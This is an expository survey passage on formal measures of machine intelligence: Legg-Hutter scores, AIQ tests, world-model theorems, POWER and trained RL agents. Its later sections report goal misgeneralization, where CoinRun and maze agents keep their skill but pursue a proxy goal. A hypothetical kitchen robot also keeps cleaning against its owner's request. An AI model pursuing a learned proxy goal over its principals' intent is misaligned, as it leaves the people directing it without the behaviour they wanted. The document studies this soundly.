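An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, since negating them cannot change what it does. For this agent V(π, μ′) = −V(π, μ), and because the twins have equal weights, their terms in Υ cancel:

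2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) + 2^(−K(μ′)) V(π, μ′) = 2^(−K(μ)) [V(π, μ) − V(π, μ)] = 0

Some environments are their own twins, such as one that gives a reward of +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the toss of a fair coin. These contribute 0 on their own, so the agent's Υ is exactly 0.

The symmetry theorem extends this to all agents. If K(μ) = K(μ′) for every computable environment, then Alexander and Hutter prove that

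Υ(π′) = −Υ(π)

for every agent π. They also give an informal reason to want this property. Imagine an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then behaves as π on heads and as π′ on tails. Its dual is the same agent with heads and tails swapped. Relabelling a coin should not affect anyone's intelligence, so the coin-tossing agent should score 0, and its score is the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π′).

An agent that behaves the same way under a goal g and its opposite, −g, loses under one exactly what it gains under the other. The folded measure therefore reflects some failures to adapt to the goal, although none of its symbols stands for a goal.

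An agent can respond to its rewards and still score 0. An agent that repeats an action after any gain or loss, and changes its action only after a reward of 0, is also its own dual, so it scores 0.

Symmetry also doesn't determine how far above 0 a good learner scores. A symmetric machine could assign a weight of 1/4 to an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 at the start and nothing afterwards, 1/4 to its twin, and almost nothing to all the others. Every agent, including AIXI, would then score close to 0. Requiring more symmetry would not necessarily help, because if every reassignment of rewards had the same weight, Hibbard's result would apply and all agents would tie.

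### One asymmetric pair and the Garden of Eden

The 0 for reward-ignoring agents was the first exact value of Υ for a computable agent, according to Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. They calculate others by breaking the symmetry for a single pair of twins. On their machine, one chosen environment has K(μ) = 1 and K(μ′) = 2, while every other pair has equal complexities. All the other terms cancel for a reward-ignoring agent, which leaves

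Υ(π) = (1/2 − 1/4) V(π, μ) = V(π, μ)/4

If μ gives a reward of 1 at the start and nothing afterwards, every such agent scores 0.25. A one-bit difference between two programs is enough to give a substantial score to an agent that does nothing.

Alexander and Pedersen then use a "Garden of Eden" as μ. The agent receives 1 at the start and permanently loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. One agent takes that action with probability 1% in each cycle, and another with probability 99%. After n cycles, the first agent still has its reward with probability 0.99^n and the second with probability 0.01^n. For n = 100, these are about 37% and practically zero. But both probabilities approach 0 as n grows, so V and Υ are 0 for both agents, although the first is clearly the better choice for any job that ends.

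Alexander and Pedersen propose a solution that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Their version of Υ uses the expected total after each number of cycles, not only its limit, so the first agent scores higher by an infinitely small amount. Discounting later rewards would also separate the two agents, but Legg and Hutter had decided against it. The reference machine in this example is highly contrived, and Alexander and Pedersen only conjecture that more familiar machines lead to similar paradoxes.

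The paradox comes from adding up rewards over an infinite future, so separating goals from worlds would not remove it. But the paradox does show that a fixed habit can count as intelligence on an asymmetric machine. An agent that never takes the forbidden action scores 0.25 without looking at its rewards, because its habit happens to suit the favoured goal.

### Skilled agents that score 0

Deep Blue plays to win, whatever rewards it receives. On Hibbard's machine that favours chess, it scored close to 0.5. A symmetric version of that machine would give equal weight to the same game with the rewards negated, so Deep Blue would score exactly 0. An agent that does nothing would also score 0, if doing nothing counts as an action. Alexander and Hutter suggest measuring chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. This could work for an agent that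 learns from rewards, but a world-class player whose goal is built in would score 0 on a symmetric machine of this kind.

An agent could understand its world perfectly and still score 0, as a brick would, because it pursues a goal of its own. Giving them the same score is reasonable if rewards are the only way to give the agent a new goal. If someone can edit the agent or explain the goal to it, the agent is very different from a brick.

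People can also ignore a goal that someone sets them. The reader who objected to Ngo's paraphrase of Legg and Hutter's definition gave the example of a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each item is a pattern with a missing piece to choose, without any particular interest in doing so. Ngo replied that he did not see what the example was meant to show. It shows, among other things, that V depends on both ability and willingness. A child who could solve the items but ticks boxes at random gets the same result as one who cannot solve them, so a low value could come from a lack of either.

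Like Legg and Hutter, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, cannot conceive of a way to measure the intelligence of an agent with no goal-driven behaviour. That is a fair point about the brick, but the child does have goals, such as getting out to the playground. The child might score much better if the examiner let children leave early for correct answers, so the low score may mean only that the examiner offered the wrong reward.

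Rewards can complicate a test even for a willing subject. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, notes that tests of ability usually give no rewards during the task, because the effects of rewards are hard to control and understand.

Even an agent that responds to its rewards may respond only to their sign. Suppose a robot can vacuum or stay idle on each of two days. It vacuums on the first day, and does so again on the second unless the first day's reward was negative. If its owner gives a reward of 1/2 for each day of vacuuming, its total is 1. If the reward is -1/2 instead, the robot stops after the first day with a total of -1/2. Its average across these twin environments is 0.25, compared with 0 for a robot that always vacuums. Yet its owner can only use a negative reward to stop it from vacuuming, not to direct it to another chore, such as doing the dishes.

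Alexander and Hutter also discuss agents that score below 0. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test needs as much knowledge as someone who gets every answer right, so one could measure intelligence by the absolute value of Υ. They regard both measures as valid. Υ measures performance, while its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

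An agent that minimises reward is also much easier to use than one that ignores it, since an owner can negate the rewards. But the owner first has to know that the agent's score is negative, and Alexander and Hutter construct a symmetric machine for which no program can reliably determine this from a description of the agent. They leave open whether a better-behaved symmetric machine exists. Taking the absolute value doesn't change the scores of Deep Blue or the uninterested child, which are 0.

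### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an anytime test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a simplified version without the anytime feature. The subject and two other agents, called Good and Evil, move between connected cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat the same sequence of moves from random starting cells. Neutral symbols represent them on the screen, so the subject has to work out which is which.

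Swapping the roles of the two symbols negates the rewards without changing how anything moves on the screen, so it produces a reward-negated twin. If each symbol is equally likely to represent Good, a subject who always follows the same symbol can expect a total of 0. To do better, the subject has to notice which symbol brings gains.

Each test had seven exercises, with spaces of 3 to 9 cells and 350 moves in all. Twenty people from a university department each took one test. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, took the same 20 tests. It averaged 0.259 per move and the people averaged 0.237, but the difference was not statistically significant.

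Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They thought the test was not general enough, and noted that they had tuned the algorithm by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments. Legg and Veness suspected that people did no better because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms.

Rewards tended to fall as patterns became more complex, both for people (correlation −0.26) and for Q-learning (−0.44). *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) also found that Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, though its stated aim was to show that such tests can work in practice, not to pick a winning algorithm. The anYnt project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists experiments from 2012 on competition and cooperation.

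All seven exercises have essentially the same goal of visiting cells where Good has left a reward. Only the identity of Good is unknown. The test varies the world considerably but changes the goal only by reversing it, so it would not show whether a subject could take on a different kind of goal.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness designed a test with a much wider range of goals. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they estimate Υ by testing the agent in environments that are random programs. The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. Any particular short program is more likely to be drawn than any particular long one, so simple environments count for more. Each program reads the agent's actions and produces an observation and a reward between −100 and +100.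 Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long or lacked either a read or a write instruction. The agent's average result is its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

The first bit of each program determines whether the machine negates the rewards, a device that Alexander and Hutter later used to construct their symmetric machines. Legg and Veness ran each sampled program both with and without the negation. For an agent that acted at random, the two results had a strong negative correlation, as expected from the cancellation argument. For the other agents, estimates made with this pairing were typically less than 1.5 times as efficient as estimates made without it.

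With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which chooses every action at random and had an AIQ of 0.
- Freq, which usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning.
- Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives.
- HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
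- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Scores were lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI lost its lead there because it learned slowly. Legg and Veness got qualitatively similar results when they made small changes to the reference machine, but they did not test a fundamentally different one.

Freq is in a sense the opposite of Deep Blue. It notices what brings reward but ignores everything it observes, and it still scores above 0. An agent that models its observations perfectly but ignores its rewards has an expected AIQ of 0. Understanding the world therefore raises an agent's score only if the agent is also somewhat sensitive to the goal.

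AIQ also counts the rewards an agent earns while it is finding out what the goal is. Schaul and colleagues propose a separate learning phase in which rewards don't count. The agent decides when to end this phase, and the environment then resets for the evaluation. In the two-button example above, the agent that switches after a loss could use the learning phase to find the right button and then score 1 in both environments. An agent that always presses A would still average 0. The penalty for ignoring the goal would therefore be larger, because a trial run would no longer lower the first agent's score.

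Researchers have rerun the test several times. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) closely reproduced the results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but reported different values for MC-AIXI. Vadinský and Zeman's *AIQ POA* (2024) extended the code to Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's policy directly. With enough training, they reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, though the agents differed greatly after short training. Vadinský and Dvorák's *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2025) evaluated a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. All these reruns tested agents that learn their goal from rewards, not language models, which people usually direct with written instructions.

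## Does success with many goals show the same thing as success in many worlds?

No, success in many worlds shows more. An agent that succeeds with many goals in one world reveals how that world responds to its actions. An agent that keeps succeeding at one goal while the world changes also has to know what causes what, at least among the things that affect its goal. Success with one goal in one world reveals far less than either. Theorems support all three claims, though under different assumptions. The worked examples below with doors, sprinklers, lamps and robots are original illustrations, not published results.

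### Many goals in one world

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* is about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a description of their goal as an input. It assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

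Let p be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. An observer who doesn't know p can calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, and the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two composite goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. The observer asks it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 10 pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how any push turns out, so its only real decision is which arm to raise.

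| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches arms when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates p as 7/10. The switch happens at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average, so more pushes give a finer estimate. A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but only where the two chances are fairly close. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could raise its right arm at k = 7, because 0.38 is 62% of 0.62, but not at k = 8, so the observer's estimate would be 0.7 or 0.8.

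Each push adds two subgoals to the sequence and the raised arm adds one, so 10 pushes make a goal of depth 21. If the goals are deep enough, even a very unreliable agent's behavior reveals the door's probability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) reveals it to within 0.05 if it does so on goals with 840 pushes. Small probabilities are harder to recover. A door that opens once in a thousand pushes would look as if it never opened, unless the goals were very deep.

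An agent's choices on one-step goals don't reveal any individual probability. If an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", its choices show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. It would choose A over B whether their chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The longer goals avoid this problem because the first action commits the agent to one of two different outcomes, so its choice depends on how the probabilities of those outcomes compare.

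A simpler version of the method doesn't need every goal of depth n. The observer asks the robot to choose between, say, ten openings in a row and k failures in a row. Ten openings have a probability of about 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027, so an optimal robot switches to the ten openings at k = 3. Placing the switch halfway between 2 and 3 and solving p^10 = (1 − p)^2.5 gives an estimate of about 0.72. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

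Cifuentes also extends the theorem to worlds that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that act at random but have a failure rate below 1/2. That limit matters because a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and then do its best. It would always achieve at least half the best possible chance, whatever p is, so we could learn nothing about the door from its choice of arm.

*General agents contain world models* also reports an experiment in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and the extraction method used only their choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the second figure only to 0.031, presumably because the remaining error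 came mainly from what the agents themselves didn't know. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but because these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, it doesn't show that an agent built without one will acquire it.

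Failure is much harder to interpret than success. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent performs badly enough on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the world in which its behaviour on those goals counts as competent. For example, a robot that keeps raising the wrong arm may be bad at planning or may believe that the door is stuck. If one assumes that the agent acts competently given its beliefs, the method used for the original theorem recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

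Like Υ, the theorem depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish a look-up table from a planner. Both contain enough information to work out good behaviour for goals outside the tested set, but only the planner could use that information without help.

### One goal under many changes to the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and changes the world. The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some facts, and receives a payoff that depends on its decision and on the state of the world. The observer knows the payoff rule. The decision must not affect any of the facts that determine the payoff, as with a diagnosis or a forecast. The best decision must also depend on how the world works, since otherwise the agent wouldn't need to know anything about the world.

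The changes are interventions on the world's variables, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value, shifting it by a constant, hiding it from the agent, or choosing among such changes at random. The agent knows about the change but gets no chance to practise. Coping with an unknown change is harder, so it requires any knowledge that coping with a known change requires. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* addresses this harder case with an agent that tracks its uncertainty about both the current state and the change.

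For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal decisions under every such change determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff. The model contains a graph of which variables directly cause which others, and all the probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as those where a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

The proof again looks for the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a pavement will be wet, and 0 otherwise. If someone turns on a nearby sprinkler, the pavement gets wet 80% of the time, so the best prediction is "wet". If someone dries the pavement by hand, the best prediction is "dry". Now let the first intervention happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The pavement is then wet with probability 0.8q, and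 an optimal forecaster switches from "dry" to "wet" when this reaches a half:

0.8q = 0.5, so q = 0.625

An observer who sees the switch at 0.625 can calculate that the chance of a wet pavement with the sprinkler forced on is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The same procedure with the sprinkler forced off might give 0.1. Since the two numbers differ, the sprinkler affects the pavement. If the chance of a wet pavement is 0.45 when nobody touches the sprinkler, the observer can infer that the sprinkler is on half the time, even though the forecaster never made a prediction about sprinklers.

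Richens and Everitt prove that the result still holds when the agent makes small mistakes. If the agent's expected payoff always falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. A forecaster that may fall short by up to 0.01 could switch anywhere between q = 0.619 and q = 0.631, which gives estimates between 0.79 and 0.81. If it may fall short by up to 0.1, the estimates range from 0.73 to 0.89. Errors of this size can hide weak causal links, so the observer may recover only part of the graph.

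They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with little loss under these changes. Their main theorems don't cover agents whose decisions affect the world, such as a robot moving around a house, though they expect that the theorems can be extended to such agents. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up paper in which, according to its title, the conclusion holds "even under mediation", meaning even when the agent's decisions affect the world.

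### Why changes to the world reveal more

*General agents contain world models* combines the two results and concludes that coping with new worlds takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp and raises a dial at the same moment, 90% of the time. A robot that knows this can plan for any goal involving the lamp and the dial without knowing whether the lamp drives the dial or the dial's circuit drives the lamp. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the dial stays down if the lamp drives it and still rises if its circuit drives the lamp, so a robot that has to cope with this change needs to know which drives which.

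In the other direction, Richens and Everitt argue that optimal decisions for one goal under every change to the world contain enough information to work out optimal decisions for other goals. This holds only for goals about the same part of the world. From the forecaster's predictions under every possible disturbance to the pavement, one can work out everything that affects whether it is wet, but nothing about the colour of the neighbour's car, so the predictions might not help with a new goal involving cars.

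The "many worlds" here are also much more alike than the worlds in Υ. They are all modified versions of one causal system, and the agent learns which modification was made. Υ adds up the agent's performance across unrelated worlds, and the agent is told nothing about which one it is in. A high Υ doesn't show that the agent knows the causes in any particular world, especially since it may have failed in that world.

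Both theorems assume that the observer knows the goal. Without that assumption, the ambiguity of the two buttons returns, because the same choice could come from a different goal or a different belief about the world. *General agents contain world models* points out a symmetry with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. An observer generally has to see the agent in several worlds to fully determine its goal, and has to see it pursue several goals to fully determine the world.

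### One goal in one world

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about the world from a single optimal policy. The world has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The agent sees the state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and initially treats every possible set of them as equally likely.

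Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

of information about the world. Take any two policies, and wherever they choose different actions in a state, swap the effects of those two actions. A world in which the first policy was best becomes one in which the second is best, and the observer considered both worlds equally likely. So every policy has the same chance of being the best one. Ties have zero probability, and finding out the best policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to a fraction 1/mⁿ of what they were.

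With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so the observer learns 3 bits from finding out which one is optimal. Each of the six combinations of a state and an action can lead to any of three states, which takes two probabilities to describe, so the whole world takes 12 probabilities. As a rough guide, specifying each probability to 4 bits would need 48 bits, or at least 16 different optimal policies at 3 bits each.

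The result is compatible with the earlier theorem that one-step goals reveal no individual probability, even though Harwood and colleagues show that the same formula can hold for an agent that maximises reward over a single step. Learning that A works better than B in some state rules out half of the possible worlds, which gives one bit of information, but A's chance of working could still be almost anything, as long as B's is lower.

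The exact figure depends on the observer's starting assumptions, but it holds for any prior that treats the actions symmetrically, including the uniform one. If the observer already thought that one policy was best in nearly every world, they would learn almost nothing from seeing an agent follow it. Harwood and colleagues leave agents that are only nearly optimal, and agents with memory, for future work.

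### Power and intelligence

The number of goals an agent can achieve in one world also depends on where it starts. Suppose a robot can do all four household chores perfectly but is locked in the kitchen, where it can only wash the dishes. It succeeds at one chore in four. A clumsier robot can go anywhere in the house but fails at each chore half the time, so it averages two in four. By goals achieved, the clumsier robot does twice as well.

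Alexander Turner and colleagues defined a measure of this kind of advantage, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Apart from some adjustments, POWER is the most reward that could be earned from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. It describes the position and not the agent, because it always assumes optimal behaviour. An agent's actual average can then be written as

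average success over goals = average best possible success − average shortfall

For the locked robot this is 0.25 − 0, and for the clumsy one it is 1 − 0.5. The first term measures how favourable the position is, so skill should be judged by the second. The failure rate in *General agents contain world models* compares each agent with the best possible agent in the same position, which gives the locked robot a failure rate of 0 and the clumsy one 0.5.

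A similar objection applies to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, in most countries and at most times in the past century, but wealth isn't intelligence. The usual reply is that the money is part of the state of the world. Power is the ability to achieve many goals from a particular position in a fixed world, whereas Υ measures how much reward an agent earns across environments when it brings only its way of choosing actions.

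This reply works for the formal definition, where an agent is only a rule for choosing actions and can't own anything. The informal definition doesn't have this restriction, and "a wide range of environments" isn't enough to exclude wealth. A billion dollars is useful in more situations than knowing when each American president died, although people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. Charisma belongs partly to the agent's rule, which includes knowing what to say, and partly to the world, which includes having a pleasant voice.

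Averaging over worlds stops one lucky starting position from dominating the score, but it isn't the main thing that separates intelligence from power. The comparison is fair mainly because every agent enters each environment in the same position, which could be arranged in a single world by starting both robots in the hallway. Averaging also doesn't help when an agent brings its advantage into every environment. A plumber with a well-stocked van will do better across a wide range of houses than an equally skilled plumber with a small toolbox. To measure their skill, someone has to decide that the van isn't part of the plumber and give both plumbers identical vans.

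### Is one reward enough?

David Silver and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward in a rich enough world can require all the abilities people associate with intelligence. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty dishes, handle them, remember where things belong and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues suggest that general intelligence could arise in the same way, because an agent with one overall goal may need to achieve many different subgoals.

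The theorems above partly support this. If the robot has to keep the kitchen clean through every kind of disturbance, Richens and Everitt's result suggests it will need a causal model of whatever affects cleanliness, and that model could also serve other goals. They cite Silver and colleagues when they discuss how general competence might arise from narrow training. But they add that an agent that needs a causal model won't necessarily acquire one, since its training data may not be enough to determine the model.

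A rich world that never changes requires less of an agent. By Harwood and colleagues' formula, an optimal policy gives 3 bits of information about a world with three states and two actions, and about 46 bits about one with 20 states and five actions. But the larger world takes 1,900 probabilities to describe, compared with 12 for the smaller one, so its policy reveals more in total, though only about a tenth as much per probability. These figures cover only what a finished policy reveals. Silver and colleagues are mostly interested in agents that keep learning, which may need to know much more along the way.

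Peter Vamplew and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective instead of a single number, partly because this lets it adapt when its priorities change. Suppose an animal has found 3 units of food and 1 of water at one place, and 1 of food and 3 of water at another. If it records only the total, both places are worth 4, and when water becomes three times as important, it can't tell which is now better. An animal that recorded the two amounts separately can work out that the first place is now worth 6 and the second 10. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that relying on a single reward would make a general AI too likely to behave unsafely or unethically.

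Separate rewards would make an agent easier to retarget, but only to different trade-offs between objectives it already tracks. For example, the animal's records would not help if it suddenly needed shade.

Varied subgoals provide a limited kind of goal breadth. The kitchen robot can switch between washing, fetching and persuading, and it may use the same planning ability for all three. But it chooses these subgoals itself because they lead to a cleaner kitchen, and it has no reason to become good at anything that doesn't. Its ability to switch between its own subgoals also doesn't mean that it will accept one from somebody else. Suppose its owner wants the kitchen to look lived-in for a photograph, with dirty plates on the table and flour on the floor. The robot knows where the plates and the flour are and can carry both, but as long as its reward depends on cleanliness, it will clean the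 kitchen instead.

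## Do trained agents acquire one kind of breadth without the other?

Trained agents can acquire one kind of breadth without the other. Some cope with a huge variety of video-game levels but run past the object they should collect when it is moved. Others can pursue a new reward without further training but do badly when the floor plan or physics changes. Both kinds of agent improve when their training includes more of the variety they lacked. The room-and-door examples below and the averages over mixed sets of levels are original calculations.

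### Many levels, one coin position

CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. Agents that trained long enough on enough levels became nearly optimal on all of them.

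In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents could still get through the levels but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill in the new situation but uses it for something other than the goal it was trained on.

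An agent that ignores the coin will still often hit it on its way through a level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so its small lead may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

As with the two buttons, one can describe the moved coin as a new world or as a new goal. If the goal is to collect the coin, only the world has changed. But if the coin marks where the agent should go, each position is a different goal, and the agents had never learned to follow the marker. Either way, nobody could send these agents to a new place by moving the coin.

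The agents also could not learn the coin's new position from rewards. Each was a fixed neural network whose only input was the screen, so in Legg and Hutter's terms its actions did not depend on its rewards. The network together with the algorithm that trains it is a different agent, which can learn to follow the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the trained agents missed it far less often.

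Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether an agent with a low reward has lost its skill or is using it for something else. They compare the probability that the agent is heading for a particular square with the probability that it is following a simple rule that links what is in front of it to its next move. They tested this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the agent was heading for a particular square was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

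It can also be hard to identify the goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no clear difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases.

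In one maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Their training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the intended goal was the line.

Skill and goals can also overlap inside an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that plan by proposing their own targets. To reject a bad target, such an agent has to judge whether and how it could reach it, which depends on the agent's abilities. Better judgement therefore reduces failures of both kinds.

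### How much variety prevents the failure

In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could later collect coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese within a region in the upper right corner. They kept relying on the cheese's location until the region was quite large.

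*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested three grid games, widely varying the proportion of levels in which the right and wrong goals required different behavior. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. A second game also needed about 10% of such levels and the third needed about 1%, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

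Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in each level, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then earns an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can produce a mouse that never looks for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

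The same problem affects tests. Suppose an agent gets every coin placed at the end of a level but only 59.13% of the coins that have been moved elsewhere. If 2% of the test levels have moved coins, it collects about 99.2% of all coins. If half of them do, it collects about 79.6%. A folded test that samples both kinds of level would include the failure in either case, but the failure would barely affect the score in the first.

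As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on levels where the agent has high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the agent will be within ε of optimal on any mix of the levels.

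The regret-based methods all worked in the corner game when 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced one, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward in each, worked in all three games even at 0.001%, the lowest nonzero proportion tested. But when it had to estimate the best possible reward from experience, it did worse than standard training in one game.

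These methods only search for environments where the agent does badly, and they don't require classifying a level as a new world or a new goal. So in these games, averaging did more to hide the failure than folding the goal into the environment did.

### One world, any reward

Other agents instead learn one world well enough to pursue many rewards in it. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced one such method, the forward-backward representation. The agent first explores without any rewards and learns where its actions lead. When somebody later supplies a reward function, the agent can pursue it without further training or planning.

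Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with a kitchen on the left and a study on the right, and each door locks behind it once it goes through. It has learned how much time it would spend in each room after turning left or right, with later time counting for less.

| Choice | Time in kitchen | Time in study | Value if only the kitchen pays 1 | Value if the kitchen pays 1 and the study pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
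| Left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The robot only has to multiply the times by the rewards. It goes left in the first case and right in the second, even if it has never received a reward in either room.

Usually the doors don't lock, and where the agent goes next depends on what it wants. A single table is then not enough. Touati and Ollivier describe each goal by a list of d numbers, z, and train two functions, F and B, that also produce lists of d numbers. If an agent in state s takes action a and then pursues the goal z, the prediction is

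discounted time spent in state s′ ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To turn a reward function r into a goal, one averages r(s′)B(s′) over the training data, and the result is z. Multiplying the predicted times by the rewards and adding them up then gives

expected total reward ≈ F(s, a, z) · z

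The agent takes the action with the highest value. F has to predict the behaviour of an agent that uses F to choose its actions, so training adjusts the predictions and the behaviour until they agree. Every action is then the best one according to a correct estimate of the agent's future reward, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy.

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, the policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. If the predictions have an average error of ε, the loss is at most 3ε times the largest total that the bound on rewards allows. The proof covers only Markov rewards in one fixed world.

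Short lists lose detail, so in one maze with a list of 25 numbers (d = 25), the agent often stopped right next to its target. About 100 numbers were enough to navigate the video game Ms. Pacman from its screen images. The targets there were 148 positions that the agent could reach only by avoiding monsters. The best version did as well as a method designed for reaching targets. Unlike that method, it could also, without retraining, avoid newly forbidden places or go to the nearer of two targets.

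Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. Giving one a new goal takes some work, but not much. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which somebody reveals the goal by labelling recorded states with rewards, typically up to 10,000 of them.

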